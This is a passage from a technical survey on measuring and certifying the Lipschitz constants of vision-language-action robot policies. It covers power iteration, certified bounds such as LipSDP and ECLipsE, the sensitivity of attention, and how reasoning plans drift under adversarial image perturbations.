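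so the part ratios multiply exactly to the loop's ratio, however badly the directions are aligned. A gap can then come only from the averaging. To reveal misalignment, one has to search for the worst direction of each part separately.

Another of their measurements conflicts with such a small constant. If one pass through the loop shrank differences by a factor of ten thousand, the first update would shrink the distance to the loop's final state by the same factor. Instead, that distance fell by about half, from 1.91 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.89 × 10⁻⁶. Distances this small are close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which may have distorted the ratios. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much products overstate the end-to-end constant, and it provides no evidence about robot policies.

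### Power iteration on the composed Jacobian

The alternative to multiplying stage constants is to treat the policy as one function from image to action and estimate the spectral norm of its full Jacobian J. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed this for controlling a network's sensitivity during training, with a single term for the whole network in place of one per layer. The method relies on automatic differentiation, which deep learning software already uses for training and which provides two operations:

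- The Jacobian-vector product (JVP) takes an image change v and returns Jv, the resulting change in the action to first order.
- The vector-Jacobian product (VJP) takes a direction u in the space of actions and returns Jᵀu, which lists how strongly each pixel value moves the action along u.

Power iteration alternates between them:

1. Fix the image, the instruction and any random noise that the policy uses. Choose a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per pixel value.
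2. Run v forwards through all the stages to get u = Jv.
3. Run u backwards through all the stages to get w = Jᵀu.
4. Replace v with w / ‖w‖ and return to step 2.
5. Stop when ‖Jv‖ no longer changes noticeably. This length is the estimate of the spectral norm, and v is the image change to which the policy is most sensitive.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For example, with J = diag(3, 1) and a starting vector of v = (0.6, 0.8), the estimate is 1.97 at first, 2.97 after one round and 2.9996 after two. Convergence is slower when the largest singular values are close together, although this affects the estimate of the norm less than the direction. The starting vector must have some component along the top singular direction, which a random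 vector practically always has.

The number of rounds a real network needs has to be found by experiment. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applied the method, with at most ten rounds per estimate, to a network that repeatedly updates an internal state. Of 1,100 estimates, 98.6% met the convergence criterion, a relative change below 0.001.

The method never forms the Jacobian matrix, which can be impractically large for the inner stages. If a vision encoder produced 256 feature vectors of 1,024 values each from a 224 by 224 colour image, its Jacobian would have 262,144 rows and 150,528 columns. Its 39 billion entries would take up about 158 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Smaller Jacobians are manageable. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) formed exact Jacobians with up to 4,096 rows and columns for single blocks of the language models Llama, OLMo and Gemma by restricting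 the input to one token.

According to *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), a VJP with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one row of the Jacobian. If a robot policy outputs an action with seven numbers, its end-to-end Jacobian J has only seven rows, so seven VJPs give the whole matrix. The spectral norm of J can then be computed exactly from the 7 by 7 matrix JJᵀ. The rows also make it possible to report displacement, rotation and gripper sensitivity separately, without mixing their units. Power iteration takes less computation when a policy outputs many actions at once. For a block of 50 future actions, the Jacobian has 350 rows and would need 350 VJPs, while ten rounds of power iteration need only ten JVPs and ten VJPs.

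A JVP takes one forward pass and stores no intermediate values. A VJP takes a forward pass that stores them and then a backward pass. For a model with billions of parameters, the memory for these values is likely to be a tighter limit than computing time. The time and memory needed for a JVP or VJP don't grow with the number of matrix entries, so one can repeat the estimate on thousands of images.

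### What the direct estimate includes and what it misses

With the direct method, the norms and units used between stages don't matter, because the calculation measures only the image and the action. It also automatically includes every path, even those that bypass the reasoning stage, and adds their contributions with the correct signs. For the earlier policy with v = 2x, r = 0.5v and a = 3r − 4v, the chain product is 3 and the sum over paths is 11. A JVP gives 3 × 0.5 × 2 − 4 × 2 = −5, so the estimate is the correct value, 5.

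A per-stage breakdown can still show where the sensitivity arises. If we follow the final v through a pure chain and record how much each stage stretches it, the factors multiply exactly to the end-to-end figure. The ratio of each factor to that stage's own spectral norm at the same image shows how much misalignment reduces the stretch, and it doesn't depend on how the features are scaled.

The result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because ‖Jv‖ cannot exceed the spectral norm at the chosen image, and that norm cannot exceed the constant over any set that contains a neighborhood of the image. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) similarly notes that power iteration underestimates the spectral norm of a single layer. A product bound is therefore slightly too low if someone computes its factors by power iteration and stops early. The error is usually tiny, but a proof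 must include a margin for it.

The estimate is also local, since it describes only infinitesimal changes to one image. Saturation can make the response to a larger change much weaker than the estimate suggests, as with the toy policy at mid-grey. Underestimating the response is more dangerous. At an image where the action has saturated, the norm is close to zero, but a moderate perturbation may push the policy into a steep region. The estimate at one image therefore does not establish a safe radius of any size.

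Finally, every stage must be differentiable, and the software must differentiate through it. A stage that picks the most likely word or action token has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and jumps where the choice changes. Power iteration uses only derivatives, so it misses these jumps and can give a misleadingly small estimate. Engineers may also block derivatives to save memory in training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* had to remove such blocks before measuring anything, because the Jacobian would otherwise have left out part of the computation. It also confirmed that the modified network computed the same states in 32-bit arithmetic.

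### Sampling and searching

One image gives only one local value, so the next step is to try many. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) did this for agents that learn to play games. It collected thousands of states that each agent visited and reported the largest Jacobian norm, which it described as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a robot, the natural sample is images from the policy's own episodes, because those are the inputs it will run on.

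The estimate depends on how the sample is summarised. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) ran power iteration at intervals along the trajectories of an image-editing diffusion model and reported the 95th percentile as the "empirical Lipschitz constant", to exclude rare numerical spikes. This percentile describes typical sensitivity reasonably well, but it discards the largest values, which determine the constant. If a spike persists when recalculated at higher precision, it is evidence of a sensitive input and no longer a reason to treat the value as an outlier.

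Sampling random perturbations is much weaker than sampling Jacobian norms. Each Jacobian norm measures the policy's sensitivity in the worst direction at that image, whereas random noise has almost no component along that direction. Trinh and colleagues' Gaussian noise ratios have this weakness, but they need no derivatives, so they work for policies that write text or choose tokens.

Gradient-based search can look for worse inputs by adjusting the image to increase the Jacobian norm. Luo and colleagues use this approach to check the constants of activation functions numerically. It fails for plain ReLU networks because, as Scaman and Virmaux point out, their Jacobian is constant within each region of inputs that activates the same units, so the gradient of its norm is zero there. The alternative is to maximise the change in action per unit of perturbation length, which works for ReLU networks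 too. PGD attacks are similar, but they usually maximise an error measure, and the image change that increases the error most may not change the action most.

Either search yields a lower bound, which can be far below the true constant. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, the grid search found 17.1. The dataset gave a lower bound of 10.04, and simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima, found 5.77. If a search can miss two thirds of the constant in two dimensions, a low result for a camera image is weak evidence that the constant is low. One verified ratio of 20 would still refute any claim that the Lipschitz constant is 10.

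CLEVER is meant to correct for large gradients that sampling misses. It draws batches of points near an input, computes the gradient norm at each point and keeps the largest norm from each batch. By extreme-value theory, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this family to the batch maxima and takes the fitted upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be above or below the true value, so it is not a bound. If a steep region is too small for any sample to hit, it doesn't affect the maxima, and the fit can't account for it. Luo and colleagues judge the method scalable and often tight but stress that it provides no formal certificate.

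### Certified methods

Certified methods prove an upper bound, and the better ones account for alignment. LipSDP does so with a property of activation functions. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δz, so Δh(Δz − Δh) is never negative. Suppose one can find non-negative weights λ_i, one for each unit i, and a positive number F such that

‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λ_i Δh_i (Δz_i − Δh_i)

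for all possible values of Δx and Δh, where Δx is the change in the network's input and Δy the change in its output. The right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ / √F, and 1/√F is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the largest F is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

If we place ReLU units between the two diagonal stages from the earlier example, the true Lipschitz constant is still 1 and the product of the stages' constants is still 100. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses a separate weight for each unit, gives a best bound of exactly 1. LipSDP-Layer, which uses one shared weight per layer, gives 50. Separate weights can rescale each feature independently, so the bound can account for the reasoning stage suppressing the same features that the vision stage amplifies.

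The drawback of LipSDP is its computing time, which grows in proportion to n⁴m⁴ for n layers of m neurons, according to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024). Doubling both depth and width multiplies the time by 256. In the paper's tests with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron could no longer finish at about 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at about 50. Users can split a deeper network into pieces and multiply the results, but each split brings back the misalignment loss that LipSDP was meant to avoid.

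ECLipsE instead breaks the problem into smaller ones, one per layer, and passes a matrix from each layer to the next. The matrix records how strongly the preceding layers stretch different directions, which a single stage constant cannot do. Computation time grows in proportion to nm⁴. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small optimisation with a formula and takes time proportional to nm³. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes with 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds with 1,000. However, ECLipsE-Fast gives looser bounds. For the two diagonal stages, it gives 71, while ECLipsE gives 1.

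Both versions bound the global constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends them to a neighbourhood of one input, where many units stay active or inactive throughout and so have a known slope. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the bound approaches the Jacobian norm at that input. For a network small enough for both methods, the local constant lies between the largest Jacobian norm found in the neighbourhood and the certified bound.

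| Method | What the result is | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | lower bound | VLA with about 7 billion parameters (Trinh and colleagues) |
| Largest sampled Jacobian norm | lower bound | ResNet50 (Khromov and Singh) |
| Gradient-based attacks | lower bound | VLAs with billions of parameters (Trinh and colleagues) |
| Power iteration on the composed Jacobian | lower bound, from one input | diffusion model with tens of thousands of state values (*Conditioning Matters*) |
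| CLEVER | neither | no fixed limit, since it needs only gradients |
| LipSDP without splitting | upper bound | about 50 layers of 80 neurons (Xu and Sivaranjani) |
| ECLipsE | upper bound | 50 layers of fewer than 300 neurons (Xu and Sivaranjani) |
| ECLipsE-Fast | upper bound | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons (Xu and Sivaranjani) |

Trinh and colleagues' ratios count as lower bounds only for deterministic policies and only after conversion from per-pixel figures.

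Architecture is now a larger obstacle to certifying a VLA than computing time. If the formula for computing time holds, ECLipsE-Fast would need about eleven minutes for 32 feedforward layers with 4,096 neurons each. But Xu and Sivaranjani's methods assume that each layer multiplies its input by a fixed weight matrix and then applies an activation function. Attention layers, which make up much of a VLA, don't fit this form because they weight their inputs by factors computed from those same inputs. Certified methods can currently be applied to a small feedforward action head, but the stages before it need other bounds.

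## The vision stage: from the scene to image features

The vision stage of a VLA is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. Trinh and colleagues report no Lipschitz constant for this stage. One can prove an upper bound by limiting the size of the inputs to the attention layers, but it is usually too large to guarantee anything. Even a small constant would describe only the response to pixel changes, and moving an object by a few millimetres can change many pixels completely.

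### The parts of a transformer block

A vision transformer splits the image into patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a weight matrix to get a vector called a token. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with patches of 16 by 16 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The patches don't overlap and all use the same matrix, so the Lipschitz constant of this step is the matrix's spectral norm.

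The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In the most common design, each block normalises the tokens, mixes them in an attention layer and adds the result to the tokens it received. It then normalises again, passes each token through a small feed-forward network and adds that result too.

The feed-forward network consists of two weight matrices with an activation function between them. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms and the activation's steepest slope. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, that slope is 1.1289. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) divides GELU by this number so that its slope never exceeds 1. The network treats each token separately, so the number of tokens doesn't affect the constant.

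Normalisation needs more care. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two usual kinds, divides a token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. If the learned scales are 1, RMSNorm multiplies a small change perpendicular to the token by 1/r, where r is the token's RMS. At r = 0.01, such changes grow 100-fold. Software usually adds a small number ε under the square root, which limits the factor to 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. The global constant is then finite, but it describes tokens close to zero, which may never occur. LipsFormer is a vision transformer designed to have a finite constant. According to Newhouse and colleagues, its official code sets ε to zero in the normalisation inside its attention layers, which may rule out any finite bound.

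The additions at the end of each half-block are residual connections, so each branch contributes a factor of up to 1 plus its constant. Like Cisse and colleagues, Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average,

(N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the branches have a constant of 3 and there are twelve layers, ordinary residual connections give a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. The weighted version gives (14/12)¹², or 6.4.

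### Why attention has no finite constant

An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a learned matrix V. To find the weights for one token, it scores that token against every token in the sequence by taking the product of the two with a learned matrix A between them. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

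Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that this holds in every p-norm, the family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. Attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to bound because attention multiplies tokens by each other to get the scores and then multiplies the softmax weights by tokens again.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, s and −s, and let A and V both equal 1. The output for the first token is

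f(t) = (t e^(t²) + s e^(ts) − s e^(−ts)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts)).

At t = 0 all three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows without bound as s increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all values of s.

The slope is steep because a small change in t shifts the weights towards a distant token. With s = 10, moving t from 0 to 0.1 raises the weight on the token at 10 from 0.33 to 0.66, and the output moves from 0 to 5.8. At t = 1, nearly all the weight is on that token and the output is almost 10, so further increases in t barely change the output until t itself is large.

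*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves the general result in the same way. When one token is zero, the derivative of its output includes a term proportional to the variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. The proof covers every p-norm and still holds with bias terms added to the scores. It also gives reason to expect large derivatives in practice when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

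### Bounds for tokens of limited size

In a real network the tokens that reach an attention layer cannot be arbitrarily large, because the normalisation layer has just rescaled them. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use this to bound the constant. If there are n tokens and none is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head in the Euclidean norm is at most

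√3 ‖V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n ),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. A head is one such weighted average, and a layer usually runs several in parallel. For the three tokens with s = 10, the bound is 624, compared with the slope of 67 found above.

Consider a small encoder with 196 tokens of 384 values each and six heads of 64 dimensions. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and the normalisation scales are 1. Then R is √384, and ‖A‖ is at most 1/8 because the layer divides the scores by √64. The bound for one head is about 2,300. Adding up the heads gives about 14,000 for the layer, and multiplying the bounds for six such layers gives about 10²⁵. This excludes the feed-forward networks and assumes that no token's RMS falls below 1 anywhere in the encoder.

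For large token counts n, the bound grows in proportion to √n. To see why, suppose all n tokens put nearly all their weight on the same token. Moving that token by δ moves every output by δ, a total Euclidean distance of √n δ. If we instead measure the largest change in any single token, the output moves by only δ and the √n factor disappears. Whether a higher image resolution makes the bound worse therefore depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the number of patches and doubles the bound.

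Castin and colleagues also prove that no upper bound that grows more slowly with n can hold for realistic numbers of tokens. If V is the identity matrix, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2, unless n is exponentially large in R². For 196 tokens, this lower bound is only about 7. The two bounds grow at the same rate with n but leave the size of the constant very uncertain.

Another of their theorems explains part of the gap. If all tokens grow in proportion, then for almost every arrangement of tokens the local constant eventually stops depending on R and is at most about ‖V‖√n, which is 14 for the small encoder. This is because, when tokens are large, nearly all of each token's attention weight falls on a single other token, and a small change doesn't alter which one. The three tokens with t = 0 are a rare exception because their scores are tied. A Lipschitz constant must cover these exceptions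 and the inputs near them, even if few images produce such inputs. Castin and colleagues add that this limit is a simplification, since attention in practice is spread over several tokens.

They used power iteration to estimate the local constant of attention layers in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on up to 100 tokens of *Alice in Wonderland* or news text. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), so four times as many tokens would raise it by a factor of 1.4. On inputs constructed to be sensitive, it grew as √n, which would raise it by a factor of 2. In the pretrained GPT-2, growth on ordinary text was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger tokens after normalisation. These results are good evidence that typical inputs are far from the worst case, but the rate may well differ for image patches.

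A vision transformer usually works with a fixed number of tokens, so Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the output of each attention layer by the bound, which would make the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1. In the small encoder this means dividing by 14,000, but the layer would amplify changes to most inputs by much less than that. The division would therefore shrink those changes to almost nothing, along with most of what the layer contributes.

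### What an enforced constant costs

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proposes a different fix, L2 attention, which bases each score on the distance between two tokens instead of their dot product and projects both tokens with the same matrix. This gives a finite bound for inputs of any magnitude. For n tokens, the bound grows roughly as √n log n in the Euclidean norm. The paper then divides the attention layer's output by the maximum-norm bound, so the layer cannot amplify a change measured in that norm.

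On next-character prediction, an ordinary four-layer transformer reached a test loss of 1.032 (lower is better). The version with only its attention layers constrained reached 1.135 with four layers and needed 16 to reach 1.029. However, it trained stably at depths where the ordinary transformer failed at the same fixed learning rate.

Constraining the whole network reduces accuracy much more. Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation layers, used weighted residual connections and divided the attention scores by the head dimension instead of its square root. They capped the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. To compute the bound, they worked out how large the tokens can become at each layer, then used those sizes to bound each layer's constant. In their main experiment, they trained language models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured accuracy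 as the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Upper bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

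The model with a useful bound loses almost half its accuracy. The model that matches the ordinary transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to be useful. If a robot policy had a constant of 10²⁶⁴ and an action tolerance of 0.14, the safe radius would be about 10⁻²⁶⁵, far below 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit camera can record in one pixel value.

The trained model may be far less sensitive than this bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues take its small activations as a sign that it operates far from the worst case. The small activations are a good reason to think the bound is loose, since the calculation allows for much larger tokens, but they aren't evidence of low sensitivity, because a function with small outputs can still have steep slopes.

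Smaller networks do better. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also trained two simple image classifiers, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both about 45% accurate on unperturbed images. The classifier with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial perturbations, but the two were trained with different algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference.

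These constraints apply throughout training, which is the main obstacle to using them in a VLA. An engineer who starts from an existing vision encoder would have to retrain it, and the results for the larger language models suggest that the retrained encoder would lose much of its accuracy or still lack a useful bound.

### From pixels to the physical scene

An upper bound on the encoder's response to pixels covers any change in the image, including one caused by moving an object. Bounding the response to the movement itself also requires knowing how much the movement changes the image. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, makes this step explicit for a small robot policy. The image is a function of the physical state, such as the positions of the robot and objects, and of nuisance factors such as lighting, background and sensor noise. The Lipschitz constant from physical state to features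 is at most the encoder's pixel constant times the constant of this image-formation map. Lee warns that the map can be extremely steep where one object hides another or where objects touch, and that the product is a bound only where the map's constant is finite.

Suppose a white box stands in front of a black background. It appears 25 pixels high and 20 pixels wide, and each pixel covers 2 mm. If the box slides 2 mm sideways, 25 pixels along one edge turn from black to white and 25 along the other from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so 150 values change by 1, and the image moves by a Euclidean distance of √150, or about 12. The image-formation map therefore stretches this displacement, measured in metres, by a factor of about 6,100. An adversarial perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a 224 by 224 image would move the image by about the same distance.

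That figure is finite only because each pixel averages the light over a small area. In a simulated camera that samples a single point per pixel, a pixel would jump from black to white as the box crossed one position, so no finite constant would exist.

Larger movements cause a different problem. The box is 4 cm wide, so once it has moved 4 cm, its old and new positions no longer overlap. The image distance is then √3,000, or about 55, and it stays at 55 if the box moves 40 cm. A pixel constant gives the same limit on the change in features for both movements, although the robot must reach to very different places.

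The pixel distance can also be large when nothing relevant has happened. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 moves the image by about 39, more than three times as far as the 2 mm slide. Turning the camera slightly affects every edge in view. With a 60-degree field of view across 224 pixels, a rotation of about a quarter of a degree shifts the whole picture by one pixel.

A good encoder should therefore ignore some large changes in the image and respond to some small ones. An upper bound does not enforce the second requirement, since an encoder that always produced the same features would have a constant of 0. Lee adds a lower constant μ, which requires the features to differ by at least μ times the physical distance, minus an allowance δ for nuisance factors. The upper constant L limits the difference to L times the physical distance, plus the same allowance.

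Both constants matter in Lee's policy because the policy treats a subgoal as complete when the current features are within a threshold τ of the goal image's features. Suppose τ = 1, δ = 0.2, L = 20 per metre and μ = 4 per metre. The upper constant L guarantees that the test succeeds whenever the physical state is within (1 − 0.2)/20 = 0.04 m of the goal. The lower constant μ guarantees that the test never succeeds at a distance of (1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.3 m or more. Without a lower constant, the test could succeed at any distance.

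No change to the architecture can guarantee a positive lower constant. If a box hides a cup, the cup can move without changing the image, so the features cannot change either. A second camera may help. With one fixed camera, Lee's policy completed 10.5% of 200 episodes on LIBERO's long-horizon tasks, and with an additional camera on the wrist it completed 40.0%. Lee suggests that the wrist camera shows more clearly where the gripper is relative to nearby objects. This is plausible but untested, and the comparison uses only one training run for each setting.

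### Feature drift under a new camera position

Published evidence on how far a VLA's features move when the scene changes consists mostly of plots. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* compares the features of SigLIP, the vision encoder of the VLA π0.5, for images from the original camera position and from a new one. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the features from the new position form a completely separate cluster. Because t-SNE tries to keep similar points together but doesn't preserve distances between clusters, the plot shows that the encoder separates the two camera positions but not how far the features move. The paper also tests changes in lighting but reports no feature distances for them.

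Its repair experiment is more informative. The researchers added small corrections to the vision encoder's weights, trained these corrections on a single demonstration from the new camera position, and left the action stage unchanged. The two clusters then lay next to each other, and the robot succeeded consistently on five real manipulation tasks. Since correcting the encoder was enough, the original failure probably arose in the vision stage.

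The paper also offers a bound that links the drift to the actions:

average change in the action distribution ≤ L × average distance of the new features from z*,

where z* is the average feature vector for the original camera position. It measures the change in actions by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. This handles policies that choose their actions at random, but the distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless once the right-hand side does. It also doesn't isolate the effect of moving the camera. Images from the original position differ from their own average too, so the right-hand side is positive even without any shift. And the proof assumes that a finite L exists near the relevant features without estimating it.

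Feature drift would be easier to interpret as a fraction of the typical distance between the features of two randomly chosen images. Lee sets the subgoal threshold at a tenth of that distance, so a change in lighting that moved the features by more than 0.1 on this scale could by itself make the policy miss a completed subgoal.

Lee also proposes, but does not carry out, a way to estimate the constants. In simulation, where the physical state is known, one can sample many pairs of scenes under different lighting and plot the feature distance against the physical distance. The upper edge of the cloud of points gives an estimate of L, and the lower edge gives an estimate of μ. Sampling can miss the worst pairs, so the estimate of L tends to be too low and that of μ too high, both of which make the encoder look more reliable than it is.

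## Reasoning written out as text

DeepThinkVLA writes its plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Under greedy decoding, it writes the token with the highest score. This choice has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the output jumps whenever the top two tokens swap rank.

### A choice between two words

Suppose the plan begins with "pick up the" and the next word is either "cup" or "bowl". The image affects the choice through a single feature x:

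score of "cup" = 2.0 + x, score of "bowl" = 2.2 − x.

The scores are equal at x = 0.1. Below that value the model outputs "bowl", and above it "cup". Represented as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two outputs are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Moving x from 0.099 to 0.101 changes the output by 1.41, which is 707 times the change in x. Moving it from 0.0999 to 0.1001 gives a ratio of 7,071. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for a set of inputs that includes the tie. Away from the tie the word doesn't change, so the local constant is 0.

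A modest average amplification ratio is no evidence that a text-writing policy responds continuously, because averaging over many inputs hides the jump. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01 changes the word in about 1% of cases, so the mean ratio is 0.01 × 1.41 / 0.01 = 1.41. A step of 0.001 gives the same mean, although the largest ratio rises from 141 to 1,414.

A greedy stage can still have a safe radius. By the rule for classifiers, the radius for each word is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the scores. At x = 0 the gap is 0.2 and the constant is √2, so the radius is 0.1, exactly the distance to the tie. The radius for a whole plan is the smallest radius among its words, because the model chooses each word after the same preceding text as long as no earlier word has changed. But one near-tie anywhere in the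 plan, even between words as similar as "near" and "beside", brings the plan's radius close to zero.

### From one text to a distribution over texts

The usual repair is to measure how far the probabilities of the possible texts move. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a model that samples draws each word with its probability. In the example,

P("cup") = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 − 2x)).

Moving x from 0.099 to 0.101 raises this probability from 0.4995 to 0.5005. The slope never exceeds 0.5, so the jump has gone.

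For two distributions P and Q over texts, the total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all texts y. As with actions, this is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no text. With only two words, it equals the change in the probability of either word, so the example has a constant of 0.5.

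A larger vocabulary doesn't increase this constant. If each score i changes by a small amount η_i, the probability p_i changes by approximately p_i(η_i − η̄), where η̄ is the probability-weighted average of the changes. The total variation distance is therefore about ½ Σ p_i |η_i − η̄|. If no score changes by more than η, that sum is at most η, so the distribution moves by at most η/2. Adding up small steps extends the bound to larger changes.

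Many models divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which divides the bound on the score changes by the same number. At a temperature of 0.1 the constant in the example is 5, and at 0.01 it is 50. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, puts all the probability on one text, so the total variation distance between two greedy outputs is either 0 or 1. The repair therefore works only for a policy that samples its text. For a greedy policy, the softmax probabilities show how close the scores are but don't measure how the robot's plan varies.

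The changes add up over a sequence. Suppose that a perturbation moves the distribution of word t by at most ε_t, whatever the preceding words. Now write two texts in parallel, one for each image, and match the random draws as closely as possible. While the texts agree, they differ at word t with a probability of at most ε_t. The probability that they ever differ is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) ... (1 − ε_n) ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + ... + ε_n,

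and the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole texts cannot exceed this probability. For a plan of 60 words with ε_t = 0.005 each, the sum is 0.30 and the tighter bound on the left is 0.26. The bound on the constant thus grows in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas repeated updates of a continuous internal state give a product of constants. With a per-word constant of 0.5, a 60-word plan has a bound of 30, and the sum stops being informative once the perturbation reaches a length of 1/30.

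### What the bound guarantees for a single run

A distribution-level constant limits how often the text changes but not how much the action changes when it does. Suppose the arm moves at −0.5 after "cup" and at +0.5 after "bowl". If all possible actions lie within a distance D of each other, the average action changes by at most D times the total variation distance. Here D = 1 and the distribution-level constant is 0.5, so the average action changes by at most 0.5 times the change in x. It therefore stays within a tolerance of 0.14 for any change in x up to 0.28.

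In a single run, the action may change by much more than the tolerance. At the edge of that radius, the word can differ in up to 14% of runs, even with the same random number for both images. In those runs the action changes by 1.0, about seven times the tolerance. With fresh random numbers, two runs near the tie produce different words about half the time, even when the image doesn't change.

If the action head also reads the image directly, the bound needs a second term for that path:

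change in average action ≤ D × TV + L_direct × ‖change in features‖.

As before, L_direct must hold for every text the stage can write.

### Plan drift in DeepThinkVLA

Trinh and colleagues measured how DeepThinkVLA's plan changes when FGSM perturbs the image. They held the clean plan fixed while computing each perturbation, and chose pixel changes that pushed the action tokens away from their clean values. They then ran the whole policy on the perturbed image, including the step that generates the plan. Because the attack targeted the actions, any change in the plan was a side effect.

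The edit distance between clean and attacked plans, which is the share of one text that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to obtain the other, rose from 0.37 at ε = 2/255 to 0.43 at ε = 32/255. Over the same range, the mean change in action roughly doubled, from 0.52 to 1.03, and success fell from 86.2% to 25.8%. Most of the plan drift was therefore already present at the smallest perturbation, as one would expect if many words were nearly tied with an alternative. But the drift could also come from comparing separate clean and attacked episodes. Once the actions differ, the camera shows different scenes, so later plans would differ even if the attack stopped.

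Across 3,000 records, the drift in the plan and the change in action had a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variance. The number of records matches 600 episodes at each of the five perturbation strengths. If the records pool all strengths, some of the correlation would arise because stronger perturbations increase both quantities. Even at one strength, the image could alter the plan and the actions separately. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a chain from image to plan to action.

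### Changing the plan while the image stays the same

Editing the plan directly tests the link from plan to action. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object's name in the plan with a random one, success fell from 93.0% to 87.0%, but when they shuffled the plan, it was 95.5%. A shuffle can move most of the text, while a swap changes only a few words, so edit distance may be a poor predictor of how much an edit affects the action.

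Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied the swap in more detail in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. It reduced performance by 19.3 percentage points on the goal suite, 6.2 on the spatial suite, 4.7 on long-horizon tasks and 3.2 on the object suite. The ten tasks of the goal suite share one scene, so only language determines what the robot should do. Most of the long-horizon scenes have just one task, so the image largely determines what to do.

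On the goal suite, they also put a wrong object into the instruction, with and without a correct plan. Each condition covers 600 episodes:

| Instruction | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | written by the model | 97.3% |
| correct | object names swapped | 76.5% |
| object names swapped | written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| object names swapped | correct plan inserted | 59.3% |

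Inserting the correct plan recovered 47.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and success rose on all ten tasks. This is strong evidence that the plan affects the actions, because nothing else in the last condition named the right goal. But the plan doesn't control them alone, since success was still 38.0 points below that of the undisturbed policy. Before the run, the team had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points.

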